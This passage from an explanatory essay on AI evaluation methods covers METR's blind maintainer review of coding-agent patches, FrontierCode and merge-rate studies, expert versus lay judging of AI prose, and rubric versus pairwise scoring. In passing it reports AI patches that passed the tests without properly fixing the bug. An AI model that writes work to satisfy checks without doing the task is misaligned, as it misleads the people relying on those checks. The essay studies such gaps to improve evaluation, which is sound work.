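| They accept 81% of good patches and no bad ones | 42% |

The baseline's margin of error runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which is wide because the baseline comes from 47 patches. The study's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

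The same *a* may also not hold for human and AI patches. A maintainer might recognise a human patch as code already in the project and accept it for that reason, which would make the baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. Machine-written code often has a recognisable style, so a maintainer who distrusts it could mark down good work, which would also make the models' scores too low. But the adjusted scores could instead be too high. Brand and Denain found that half of the benchmark's tasks date from 2020 or earlier, and maintainers may have rejected some human patches because standards have risen since. A model trained on newer code might meet the newer standards, in which case its adjusted score would be too high. The study also doesn't directly measure how often two maintainers agree, because the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches.

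On the progress ratings, human patches averaged about 90% of the way to a mergeable state, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. At least half of the rejected human patches were therefore nearly mergeable, and the maintainers' objections to them probably concerned details. METR repeated the comparison, this time counting a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. Before any adjustment, the gap between test scores and maintainer scores fell from 34.9 percentage points to 23.8, so objections to small details explain only part of it.

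### The gap and the trend

After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than their maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. The average scores can be worked out from this gap and the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points. The adjustment divides the maintainers' acceptance rate *x* by 0.68, which raises it by 0.47*x*. This narrowed the gap by 10.7 points, so *x* is about 23%. On average, then, the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or about 33% after adjustment. Maintainers rejected about three in five of the AI patches that had passed the tests, and about one in three of the human patches.

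The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect strict project conventions or a strict reviewer. The three projects don't include Django, but the models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

The gap may also be somewhat exaggerated, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of all failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 2 points. But one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would cut the gap roughly in half. The patches were not a random sample, and the faulty tests that OpenAI found make a rate above 3.7%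 plausible. Faulty tests matter most for the strongest models, because their few remaining failures are more likely to come from tasks with such tests.

The evidence about progress is weaker still. METR fitted a straight line through the five models' scores by release date. The adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). Without the adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6). Combining the two figures as before gives a yearly gain of about 28 points on the tests and 18.5 points in adjusted maintainer scores.

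The difference depends heavily on GPT-5, which scored well on the tests and poorly with the maintainers. Among only the models that led the field on their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. On the scikit-learn tasks alone, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores, though this could also be noise.

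### What a yes-or-no verdict hides

The researchers also converted the scores to time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
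| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about six times as long when measured by tests as when measured by maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough, because few tasks in the benchmark are much shorter than 15 minutes or longer than an hour. METR trusts that the difference is large but does not trust the trends. Becker, one of the researchers, was not very troubled by the difference. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even gaps of two to ten times close quickly. At that rate, a sixfold gap would close in 8 to 16 months, assuming the time horizon based on maintainers' judgments grows as fast as other measures of capability. The study's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

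Maintainers accepted few more patches from Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their reasons for rejection suggest that Opus 4 was better. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, and maintainers objected only to the quality of their code, such as poor style. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests hardly changed, and the improvement was mostly in code quality. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug.

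An invented example shows how much a plain verdict can lose. Suppose that an old and a new model each write 100 patches:

| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 22 |
| Works, but rejected for code quality | 25 | 40 |
| Passed the tests, but does not work properly | 15 | 10 |
| Failed the tests | 40 | 28 |

The acceptance rate rises by 2 points, about a third of a standard error, so anyone looking only at that number would report no gain. The share of patches that at least work rises from 45% to 62%, about 2.4 standard errors. The new model is better, but mostly because it writes more patches that work and still fall short of what the maintainers would accept. How much this gain is worth depends on the user. Someone working alone may merge an untidy patch that works, while a large project would send it back.

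### Whether acceptance stopped rising

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, concluding from the maintainer scores that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compares three descriptions of the data: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024 with no change afterward, and a constant. It uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each description to all the models but one, predicts the missing model's score, and repeats this for every model. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the rising line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant, so the constant predicted the scores best.

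All three descriptions predict badly. Their typical misses, found by taking the square roots of the errors, are 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best is only 1.4 points better than the worst.

Testing five models on 95 tasks each is also not enough to detect moderate progress. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 30% of 95 tasks, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/95), or 4.7 points, which becomes 6.9 points after dividing by 0.68. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 9.8 points. If the real gain were 10 adjusted points, about one standard error, a study of this size would have roughly a one-in-six chance of showing no gain and about the same chance of showing a statistically significant one. The true standard error is probably a little smaller because all the models attempted the same tasks, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

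Leave-one-out testing puts the rising line at a particular disadvantage here because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before any other model in the study. Predicting its score requires fitting a slope to the other four models, which were released within about seven months of each other, and extending it back eight months, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in the prediction. Even if the true scores rose in a perfectly straight line and sampling noise were the only disturbance, a constant would on average predict better than the fitted line unless the rise exceeded about 12 adjusted points a year. METR's fitted line rises by 18.5 points a year, which is not far above that threshold, and real differences between developers' models add further noise.

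If the constant were the right description, there would also have been no progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large rise in acceptance. The blog's author thought there might have been a step up at that point, but the method still selected a description without one. A test that cannot confirm an improvement that large can't rule out smaller ones later. The post does show that the maintainer scores alone don't establish steady progress during 2025. Its author also acknowledged that the study included no models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and left open whether newer ones were better.

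### Evidence on newer models

Many programmers believe that coding models improved sharply just after the study's last model. *November Inflection* (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and its author stopped writing code by hand around then. But similar accounts circulated throughout 2025. METR had found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By February 2026, it thought it likely that the tools were helping developers more than they had a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

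No one seems to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining requirements it meets, weighted by importance.

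Several checks cover things that SWE-bench Verified does not test. The grader runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix does not test the fix. It limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model compares the code with the project's conventions. In one task, a model has to route all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, only the first lines would go to the new place, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

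Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Latent Space (2026), whose writer helped build the benchmark, describes a "huge" acceleration towards December 2025 in the results on these 50 tasks. If that is right, models got much better at writing acceptable code soon after the study's last model came out.

FrontierCode doesn't replace a blind review. Maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, and software and a language model apply them, so the result depends on how well the written criteria match what a maintainer would actually decide. Lu and colleagues report no human baseline, so it's unclear whether a good human contributor would score 60% or 95%. Results from different versions also aren't directly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the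 solution online, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

Recent models still draw complaints like the maintainers'. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 commonly produced two to three times as much code as necessary. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. Ordinary tests would pass both the long and the short version. This is one person's experience with one agent, mostly in Python.

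### Why real merges are a poor substitute

Counting how often projects merge AI pull requests would be cheaper than paying maintainers to review patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) followed pull requests in five projects from January to June 2025. The projects merged 41% of those from AI agents and 80% of those from people. This suggests that the agents' work was about half as good, although a project's decision also depends on who sent the patch.

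Most of the difference in merge rates arose among pull requests that nobody other than the author had approved. Of these, 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans' were merged. Once another person had approved a pull request, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%. Someone other than the author merged 39% of all the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans', so human authors merged more than half of their successful pull requests themselves.

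The agents' pull requests may still have been worse, since people may have withheld approval from the poor ones. But the figures also reflect trust in the contributor and who has the right to merge. Among fixes for slow code, the contributor's track record was more useful for predicting acceptance than any group of features of the fix itself. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) similarly suspected that merge and rejection labels alone are an unreliable guide to what agents can do. Hiding the author, as METR did, removes most of the influence of trust and merge rights.

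### Running the check on another benchmark

An evaluator with a different automated grader can copy most of METR's design and repair its weak points. The sample should include outputs that failed the automatic check as well as outputs that passed. Failures can be a smaller sample, as long as the evaluator picks them at random and weights them correctly. If *p* is the share of outputs that pass, then

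acceptance rate = p × (acceptance among passes) + (1 − p) × (acceptance among failures).

With 58% of outputs passing, and experts accepting 40% of the passes and 4% of the failures, the overall acceptance rate is 0.58 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.04, or about 25%. Leaving out the failures would give 23%, and this underestimate grows as the grader wrongly rejects more good outputs.

Next, the evaluator adds human work that experts have already accepted in practice, in the same format and without names. A few dozen pieces are enough to show that the baseline acceptance rate is below 100%, but not to estimate it precisely. Including some work with serious planted faults also helps, because it shows how often reviewers accept bad work. That rate is the missing *b* in the adjustment formula, which METR had to assume was zero. Some of the work should go to two reviewers separately, so that the evaluator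 doesn't mistake disagreement between experts for a difference between models.

For each piece, reviewers record the verdict, the main reason for any rejection, how close the work is to acceptable, and how long it would take to repair. Repair time matters because a rejected patch that needs two minutes of tidying is much more useful than one that somebody has to rewrite. The evaluator should decide before seeing the results which categories count as an improvement, because with enough categories at least one will usually have gone up.

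If the budget allows, the evaluator gives the model a second attempt with the reviewer's comments and reports that result separately. If most rejections disappear, the low acceptance rate was mainly due to missing instructions, and adding the project's conventions to the prompt may fix much of it. If reviewers keep finding that the code doesn't do what it should, the tests are too weak, and the evaluator should strengthen them before using their scores to compare models.

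## Choosing the judges: what expert and lay readers see in writing

Unit tests can't measure the quality of prose, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model writes better than its predecessor has to ask readers. The choice of readers can determine the result. In one large experiment, trained writers saw a gain of about 300 Elo points in a model's writing quality, while lay readers saw a gain of about 60.

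### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people and models to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood. The people were 28 writers, nearly all graduates or current students of American MFA programmes (the Master of Fine Arts is the usual graduate degree in creative writing). Three of them imitated each author, which made 150 human passages, and each passage paid $75 with no time limit.

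Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage from one of the author's books. They had to recreate that passage in their own words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 passages from the same prompt. The researchers paired every human passage with an AI passage for the same author.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the original text. They left the passage that the writers had to recreate out of the training data. Each of the 30 copies wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human passages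 for that author, making another 90 pairs.

The same 28 writers were the expert judges, but they never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Judges saw the two passages in random order, without the authors' names, and said which was better written. In a separate task, they saw the original passage and said which attempt came closer to its style. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair on each question.

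Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay readers, five of whom judged each pair. They count the majority vote on each pair as one result, and add interviews with 21 of the writers and an analysis of the judges' written reasons. Because the experiment is the same, the two papers don't confirm each other independently. The expert verdicts appear to be the same ones, counted in two ways.

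### Opposite verdicts on the same passages

The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group chose the AI passage over the human one, according to the larger paper.

| Model | Quality: experts | Quality: lay readers | Style: experts | Style: lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
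| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, experts preferred the human writing. Lay readers thought the AI writing was better overall but had no clear preference on style.

The paper mostly reports these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For the quality of prompted text, the ratio is 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for lay readers. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and lower numbers favour the human text. The paper describes the expert ratios as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing. However, its analysis divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, and when readers have to choose one of the two, each of these is the inverse of the other. If the AI text wins a share *p* of comparisons, then

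odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means the AI text won about 27% of the time, and a ratio of 1.82 means it won about 57%. Experts still strongly preferred the human text, choosing it a little under three times as often as the AI text.

The smaller paper reports a higher main figure, with experts preferring the human text in 82.7% of cases, because it counts majority votes. If each expert independently picks the human text 73% of the time, at least two out of three will pick it about 82% of the time. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compared 82.7% from one study with 73% from another might think expert preferences had changed.

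The two groups also disagreed about which model wrote better. Based on comparisons with human writing, experts rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 200 Elo points above GPT-4o on quality, while lay readers rated GPT-4o about 20 points higher. An evaluator with only lay judges would have called the two models roughly equal. The comparison is indirect, because each model was judged against different human passages, and the sample is small, with only 150 verdicts behind each expert percentage for a prompted model.

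### How much of the gain lay readers saw

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's win rate for quality among experts from 19% to 58%, a gain of about 300 Elo points. Among lay readers it rose from 62% to 70%, or about 60 points. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had only 131 lay readers and found no significant change for GPT-4o among them. Lay readers' overall preference for AI writing rose from 56% to 69%, but the 56% averages all three prompted models, while the 69% covers GPT-4o alone.

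Lay readers did see the improvement in style. GPT-4o's win rate among them rose from 53% to 80%, a gain of about 230 points, compared with about 310 among experts. Experts saw similar gains in style and quality, so style probably hadn't improved much more than quality. But when lay readers judged style, they had the original passage to compare against and a specific question to answer. This suggests that evaluators who can't afford experts may get more out of lay readers by giving them a good example for comparison, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

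The paper's abstract overstates how certain it is that experts came to prefer the fine-tuned text for quality. The published margin of error for the 58% is 52% to 64%, which allows for differences between readers. But experts who read the same pair tended to agree, so their 270 verdicts carry about as much information as 115 independent ones, and the margin widens to roughly 49% to 67%. All 90 pairs also rely on just 30 AI passages. It is safer to say that fine-tuned GPT-4o matched these writers on quality and surpassed them on style. The rise from 19% is still far too large for this uncertainty to explain, even though the prompted figure covers 50 authors and the fine-tuned one only 30 of them.

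Wageman, an English teacher, points out in *AI and beauty* that asking people to imitate someone else, as this comparison did, probably makes them write worse than they would in their own voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also acknowledge that MFA writers may not be very good mimics. The result therefore doesn't mean that a fine-tuned model writes better than these people do when they write their own stories. This objection barely affects the comparison between experts and lay readers, because both groups judged the same passages.

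### Why the groups differed

In their written reasons, lay readers often said that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying what made them so. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's voice, what the characters' actions revealed, and whether an image added anything to the passage. Two experts explaining their verdicts on one imitation of the French author Annie Ernaux both complained that the weaker version spelled out class differences that the other conveyed through small details.

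Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. On quality, the experts' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for lay readers. On style, the experts' kappa was 0.58 for prompted text and 0.54 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.10 and 0.26 for lay readers.

An even split can mean different things depending on how much the judges agree. Experts judging the quality of fine-tuned text were fairly close to 50–50 overall but agreed strongly on individual pairs, so some AI passages were clearly better than their rivals and others clearly worse. Lay readers split exactly evenly on Gemini's passages, but they agreed so little with one another that the split mostly reflects different tastes or careless choices. An evaluator who reports only a 50% win rate hides this difference.

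Recruiting many lay readers makes up for some of their disagreement. By a standard formula for pooled ratings, the average rating from 19 lay readers is about as repeatable as the average from three experts. But it would still measure what lay readers like, and adding more of them wouldn't bring it closer to the experts' view.

Expertise may not be the only reason for the gap. The researchers paid experts $7.50 for each quality comparison and lay readers about $15 an hour. Reading two 450-word passages takes most people three or four minutes, but the researchers excluded lay readers for rushing only if they spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, so some may have skimmed. An experiment that paid both groups equally and had them spend the same time would show how much of the difference comes from training in writing.

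Experts may also have marked down the AI passages because they recognised them as AI. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more AI-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less often experts chose it, while lay readers showed no aversion. Clichés explained about 16% of this effect among experts, and most of it remains unexplained. After learning the results, one writer said in an interview that "you want to always be picking the person". Removing authors' names does not make a test blind if readers can tell from the style which passages are AI.

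This is less of a problem when both texts come from AI models, as when an evaluator compares a new model with an old one. But a judge who is tired of one model's mannerisms may still rate its writing lower for them, even if they don't make the text worse.

### Types of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for patterns like these across older studies of AI fiction that had reached contradictory conclusions. They combined five published datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, using 17 features such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varies. They then grouped readers by the features that best predicted their choices, without using information about who was an expert.

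The readers fell into two groups, with literature students in both. One group was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the variety of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes of mood. This difference fits the reasons judges gave in the Chakrabarty experiments.

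The evidence is weaker than it looks because each set of readers saw different stories. Business students preferred the AI text 58% of the time when comparing a small language model with average writers. Literary experts preferred it 2% of the time when comparing early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. These figures would have differed even if all the readers had had the same taste. The same problem affects the two groups, since a feature can predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories that person reads. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by showing both groups the same pairs.

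Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked people to tell poems by famous poets from AI imitations. According to Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, participants were right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Porter and Machery thought that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that non-experts mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made nonsense. Wageman adds that most participants had little background in poetry, and that they rated the AI poems more highly unless they knew AI had written them.

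Read concludes more broadly from such results that people want to prefer human writing, so when they suspect that one of two texts comes from a machine, they guess which one it is and choose the other. On this view, a preference test partly measures how well people recognise AI. If so, evaluators should avoid mentioning AI in the instructions and ask judges at the end whether they suspected that AI wrote any of the texts. But Read's explanation can't fully account for why lay readers in the Chakrabarty experiments liked AI prose, because many of them gave reasons, such as clarity, that don't depend on who wrote the text.

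### The *New York Times* quiz

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", an online quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson. Readers saw five pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by AI, and picked the one they liked better. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI writing, and they cite the quiz as independent support for their findings.

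Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* gives early results for five pairs of passages. Claude Opus 4.5's passages led in four pairs, with 66%, 54%, 69% and 51% of the vote, and the human passage led in the other with 52%.

With 86,000 readers, the sampling error on 54% is less than 0.2 percentage points. But as with the GPT-4.5 poll, many votes on a few passages don't show how readers would judge other passages. If we treat the five pairs as a sample of all the pairs the *Times* could have used, the early results average 58%, with a standard error of about 4 points. With only five pairs, the average across all possible pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 69%.

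The choice of passages makes it worse. According to the quiz's instructions, quoted in *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026), an AI model picked a good passage by a human writer for each pair and then wrote its own along the same lines. The AI therefore chose the passage its own would be compared with. The blogger objects that some of the human passages weren't especially good, and that anyone who reads modern American poetry would recognise one of them. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't have to stay coherent for long, and expects that longer ones would favour human writers.

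Wageman's account shows how the format can also distort individual votes. The instructions told readers to choose the passage they liked. In the first pair, she preferred the plainer passage but felt sure it was the AI's, so she voted for the other one, which turned out to be by Cormac McCarthy. For the rest of the quiz, she kept trying to spot the AI's passage, then lost patience and clicked almost at random. It isn't known how many other participants did the same.

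The quiz shows that many members of the public enjoy a good AI paragraph at least as much as a published human one. It can't show whether AI writing is getting better, because it tested only one model at one time.

### Whether AI writing has improved

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks their writing has hardly improved. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* (2026), he describes finishing a technical book he began in 2024, half expecting AI to make it pointless before it came out. Models had since gone from okay to superhuman at coding and mathematics, but he found them still "genuinely horrible" at long technical writing. They could get a sentence right, but whole chapters came out muddled, with confusing wording and random conceptual errors. Models wrote well under 1% of the book's sentences. Two of the models best known for their writing, GPT-4.5 and Moonshot's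 Kimi K2, were by then quite old.

Like Karpathy, he puts this down largely to the lack of an automatic check on prose that developers could train against. In his earlier Interconnects essay, *Why AI writing is mid*, he lists other obstacles. Style competes with many other training goals. Developers tune models to please the average user, which removes anything distinctive. The people who rate training examples often earn a fixed amount for each one, so they have a reason to prefer text they can read quickly.

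*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. The study gave 28 open-weight (downloadable) models the beginning of a professionally written story and compared each model's next sentence with the writer's. The human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising to the model as its own. A model's own sentences are naturally predictable to it, but the gap remained on measures that correct for this. The gap was also wider in models trained to follow instructions than in the raw versions of the same models. More surprising text tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point. These results help explain why AI prose can seem flat, but they don't show that it has stopped improving, because the study didn't compare successive generations of models.

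Some evidence points the other way. Lambert himself says that the models have become a bit better as writing assistants, and that the Claude models make useful editors. In the fine-tuning experiment, GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, went from losing four out of five comparisons to roughly even after it was trained on a particular author's books. The training cost a few dozen to a few hundred dollars per author. This suggests that much of the weakness lay in the model's default style, which a developer could change. But users of an ordinary chatbot don't get this training automatically.

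Comparing published results from different years doesn't settle it either. In Marco and colleagues' data, literary experts preferred stories by models from 2022 and 2023 only 2% of the time, while the prompted models of 2024 won 27% of their comparisons with the MFA writers. The increase may not reflect better models, because the earlier ones competed with *New Yorker* stories and the later ones with imitations written for pay.

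Readers' standards are changing too. Read notes that em dashes, and sentences that reject one idea to introduce another, now make people suspicious on social media, although both were ordinary tools of good prose a few years ago. If a 2026 model used these devices as often as a 2024 model did, expert judges in 2026 might mark it down more than judges in 2024 marked down the older model. The newer model would then score lower even if its writing were just as good.

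People may also disagree because they are testing different things. Lambert is talking mainly about chapters of non-fiction, while the Chakrabarty experiments and the *Times* quiz used short passages, most of them literary. A model could easily have improved at writing paragraphs but not chapters. How people prompt matters too. When Lambert asked Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, it planned minimally and wrote the poem without drafting or revising. He expects that making models work longer on their prose would improve it somewhat but wouldn't transform it.

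Finding out who is right would require repeating the same expert comparison with each new generation of models, which the studies described here don't do. An evaluator could write a fixed set of assignments, some of them for whole chapters, and keep every model's answers. At each new release, a panel of experts would judge the old and new answers together, mixed with human work and with names removed. Because the old answers are judged again, any change in the panel's tastes, such as a new aversion to AI mannerisms, would affect old and new models alike. Each model should write once from a simple prompt and once with time to plan and revise. If experts rated the newer models no better in either set-up, Lambert's view would look right. If experts saw steady gains and a lay panel didn't, the apparent stagnation would be partly a result of relying on lay judges.

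### Whether lay readers are wrong

Experts agree with one another, give specific reasons and can distinguish between models that lay readers rate about equally. In the Chakrabarty experiments, they also noticed clichés and over-explanation, which might tire any reader over the length of a book. Even so, lay judgments are not necessarily a less accurate version of expert ones.

Marco and colleagues reject this view. They argue that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, so differences in judgement are information about readers and should not be averaged away as noise. The experts' agreement can't settle the matter, because people with similar training may share conventions. Some of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said as much about their own programmes, and one compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the "homogenizing impulse" of American MFA programmes. The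 experts were also judging work by fellow students of such programmes, and may have liked it partly because it was familiar.

Whether a lay reader's verdict is a mistake depends on the question. One lay reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The complaint is a mistake if the question is "which is closer to Wallace's style?", but reasonable if the question is "which would you rather read?", because readers know their own preferences better than any expert does. "Which is better written?" falls somewhere between the two, which may be why expert and lay readers disagreed about it most.

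But what people choose in a quick comparison may differ from what they want. Wageman compares the AI passages to ultra-processed food, which is easy to like in a side-by-side tasting but which she wouldn't fill her shopping list with. If she is right, a lay panel's preferences after reading 450 words may not predict which book the same people would finish. An evaluator who cares about lay readers' enjoyment should therefore give them longer texts and perhaps check later whether they kept reading.

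Another reason not to rely on lay preferences to detect progress is that developers already train chatbots to produce the answers people choose in side-by-side comparisons, as Read points out. A lay panel largely repeats that test, so it may reward a model for becoming smoother and easier to read and miss improvements that make a text more demanding.

### Whose verdict to ask for

The judges should be the people who will use the work, or whose judgement the decision depends on. A company choosing a model to write its help pages should ask customers which pages they prefer, and it can also check whether they fix their problem after reading one. Literary editors would be poor judges of whether a help page works for customers. Lambert, who wants better prose from models, admits that literary writing would make them worse for most of his own purposes. A literary magazine testing whether a model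 can help with its fiction should ask its editors, because they decide what it prints. A publisher may need editors to say whether a manuscript is good enough to publish and ordinary readers to say whether they would buy it.

Expert judges are usually the better choice for testing whether a model has gained ability. In the fine-tuning experiment, lay readers saw only about a fifth of the gain in quality that experts saw.

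Users sometimes can't judge an important part of the work. Students can say whether a textbook chapter is clear, but Lambert warns that only someone who already knows the subject will catch its conceptual errors. The evaluator should then ask the students about clarity and a specialist about accuracy, and keep the two results separate.

Combining different groups of judges into one score hides important differences between them. Three experts and 19 lay readers judged each GPT-4o passage written from an ordinary prompt. Pooling all their verdicts on quality would give the AI text a 56% win rate against trained writers, although the experts chose it only 19% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues pool the groups in their results for individual authors, with 63 lay verdicts and nine expert ones for each author. Their finding that the fine-tuned text won on quality for 28 out of 30 authors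 therefore mostly reflects lay readers' preferences. An evaluation should report each group's win rate separately, along with the number of judges and how much they agreed with one another.

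## Choosing the form of judgement: rubric scores or pairwise comparisons

After choosing the judges, an evaluator has to decide what to ask them. The trained writers in the fine-tuning experiment picked the better of two passages, while METR's maintainers accepted or rejected one patch at a time. For longer professional documents, the usual options are pairwise comparison and rubric scoring, in which a judge scores a single output against a list of criteria written in advance. When practising lawyers tried both, their comparisons came much closer to the expected ranking than their rubric scores did. But a follow-up test linked about two-thirds of their preference for the better documents to length.

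### One memo, judged in two ways

Suppose another company is buying a software firm, and the firm's chief lawyer wants a memo on what the deal means for employees who hold shares or stock options. An evaluator wants to know whether a new model writes this memo better than the old one.

With a rubric, a lawyer reads one memo and works through criteria that other lawyers wrote for this task. Here is an invented extract:

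| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains what happens to shares that employees have not yet fully earned | +2 |
| Cites the section of the merger agreement that governs them | +1 |
| Warns that some employees may owe tax | +1 |
| Each invented or misquoted provision | −1 |

The lawyer scores each memo separately, marking every line of the rubric and adding up the points. The total comes with the mark for each line, so anyone can see that the new model's memo lost its points on tax.

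In a pairwise comparison, the lawyer picks the better of the two memos, with no checklist and often no way to declare a tie. A single choice doesn't show why the lawyer preferred that memo or whether either memo is fit to send, and it takes many choices to produce a rating.

### The case for comparing

The statistics of comparison go back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several days will sometimes change their mind. He treated each impression of a sample as a draw from a spread around its usual value, and worked back from the share of verdicts to the distance between the samples:

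S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the usual impressions of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of those impressions, and r is the correlation between them. The z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of verdicts a sample wins (0 for 50%, 0.44 for 67%). If the spreads are equal and r is zero, a sample that wins 67% of the time is 0.62 spreads ahead. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples, which makes r positive and partly cancels the effect of the mood. Thurstone noted that r can also be negative, when a fine sample makes the one beside it look worse.

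His paper explains how to build a scale from comparisons but doesn't claim that comparing is better than grading. Pollitt (2004) made that argument on behalf of exam candidates in *Let's stop marking exams*. He quotes the psychologist Laming's view that "there is no absolute judgment": someone who grades an essay is comparing it with remembered or imagined essays, and every examiner remembers different ones. If the examiner compares two real essays instead, their personal standard applies to both and cancels out.

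Suppose a strict lawyer would give the old memo 60 and the new one 70, and a lenient lawyer would give them 80 and 90. If the strict lawyer grades only the new memo and the lenient one only the old, the old memo wins 80 to 70, but if either lawyer compares the two memos, the new one wins.

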